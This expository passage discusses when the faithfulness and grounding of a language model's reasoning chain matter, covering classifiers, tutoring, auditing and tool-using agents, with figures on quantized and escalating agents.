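When nobody reads the reasoning behind an answer, such as a label that sorts incoming messages, false steps matter only if they make the label wrong. Hidden chains and 4-bit weights are reasonable ways to save resources here, provided the developer then measures accuracy on the actual task. A summary also has to be grounded in its source, even if nobody reads the chain. A chain that omits an influence on the answer does little extra harm if nobody reads it, but the influence itself can still do harm. For example, a sender's remark might sway the label, and the developer would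 find out only by testing messages with and without such remarks.

When someone reads the rationale, its validity and grounding matter as much as the answer. A student learning percentages needs true steps, and loses little if the model could have answered without them. An auditor checking why a model rejected a claim also needs reliance and disclosure, because a true explanation that played no part in the decision would be misleading. A chain whose beginning is hidden suits neither reader. If the device can't produce a chain good enough to read, it is better to show the answer with the passage that supports it.

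An agent that acts on its steps has the least room for error. The damage from compression can also be hard to notice. Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on tasks that required several rounds of tool use, and its success rate was 52% at 16 bits, 51% at 4 bits and 31% at 3 bits. Every version made between 7 and 8 tool calls per task, so the drop at 3 bits did not show in how active the agent was.

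An agent can escalate a single step to a larger model. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter agent that could call on the much larger Kimi K2.5 completed 58.2% of its tasks at about 5 cents each, which cut costs by 61.4%. Success depended more on the choice of large model than on the small one. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, a program should also check the amount and date against the contract itself, and stop if they differ.
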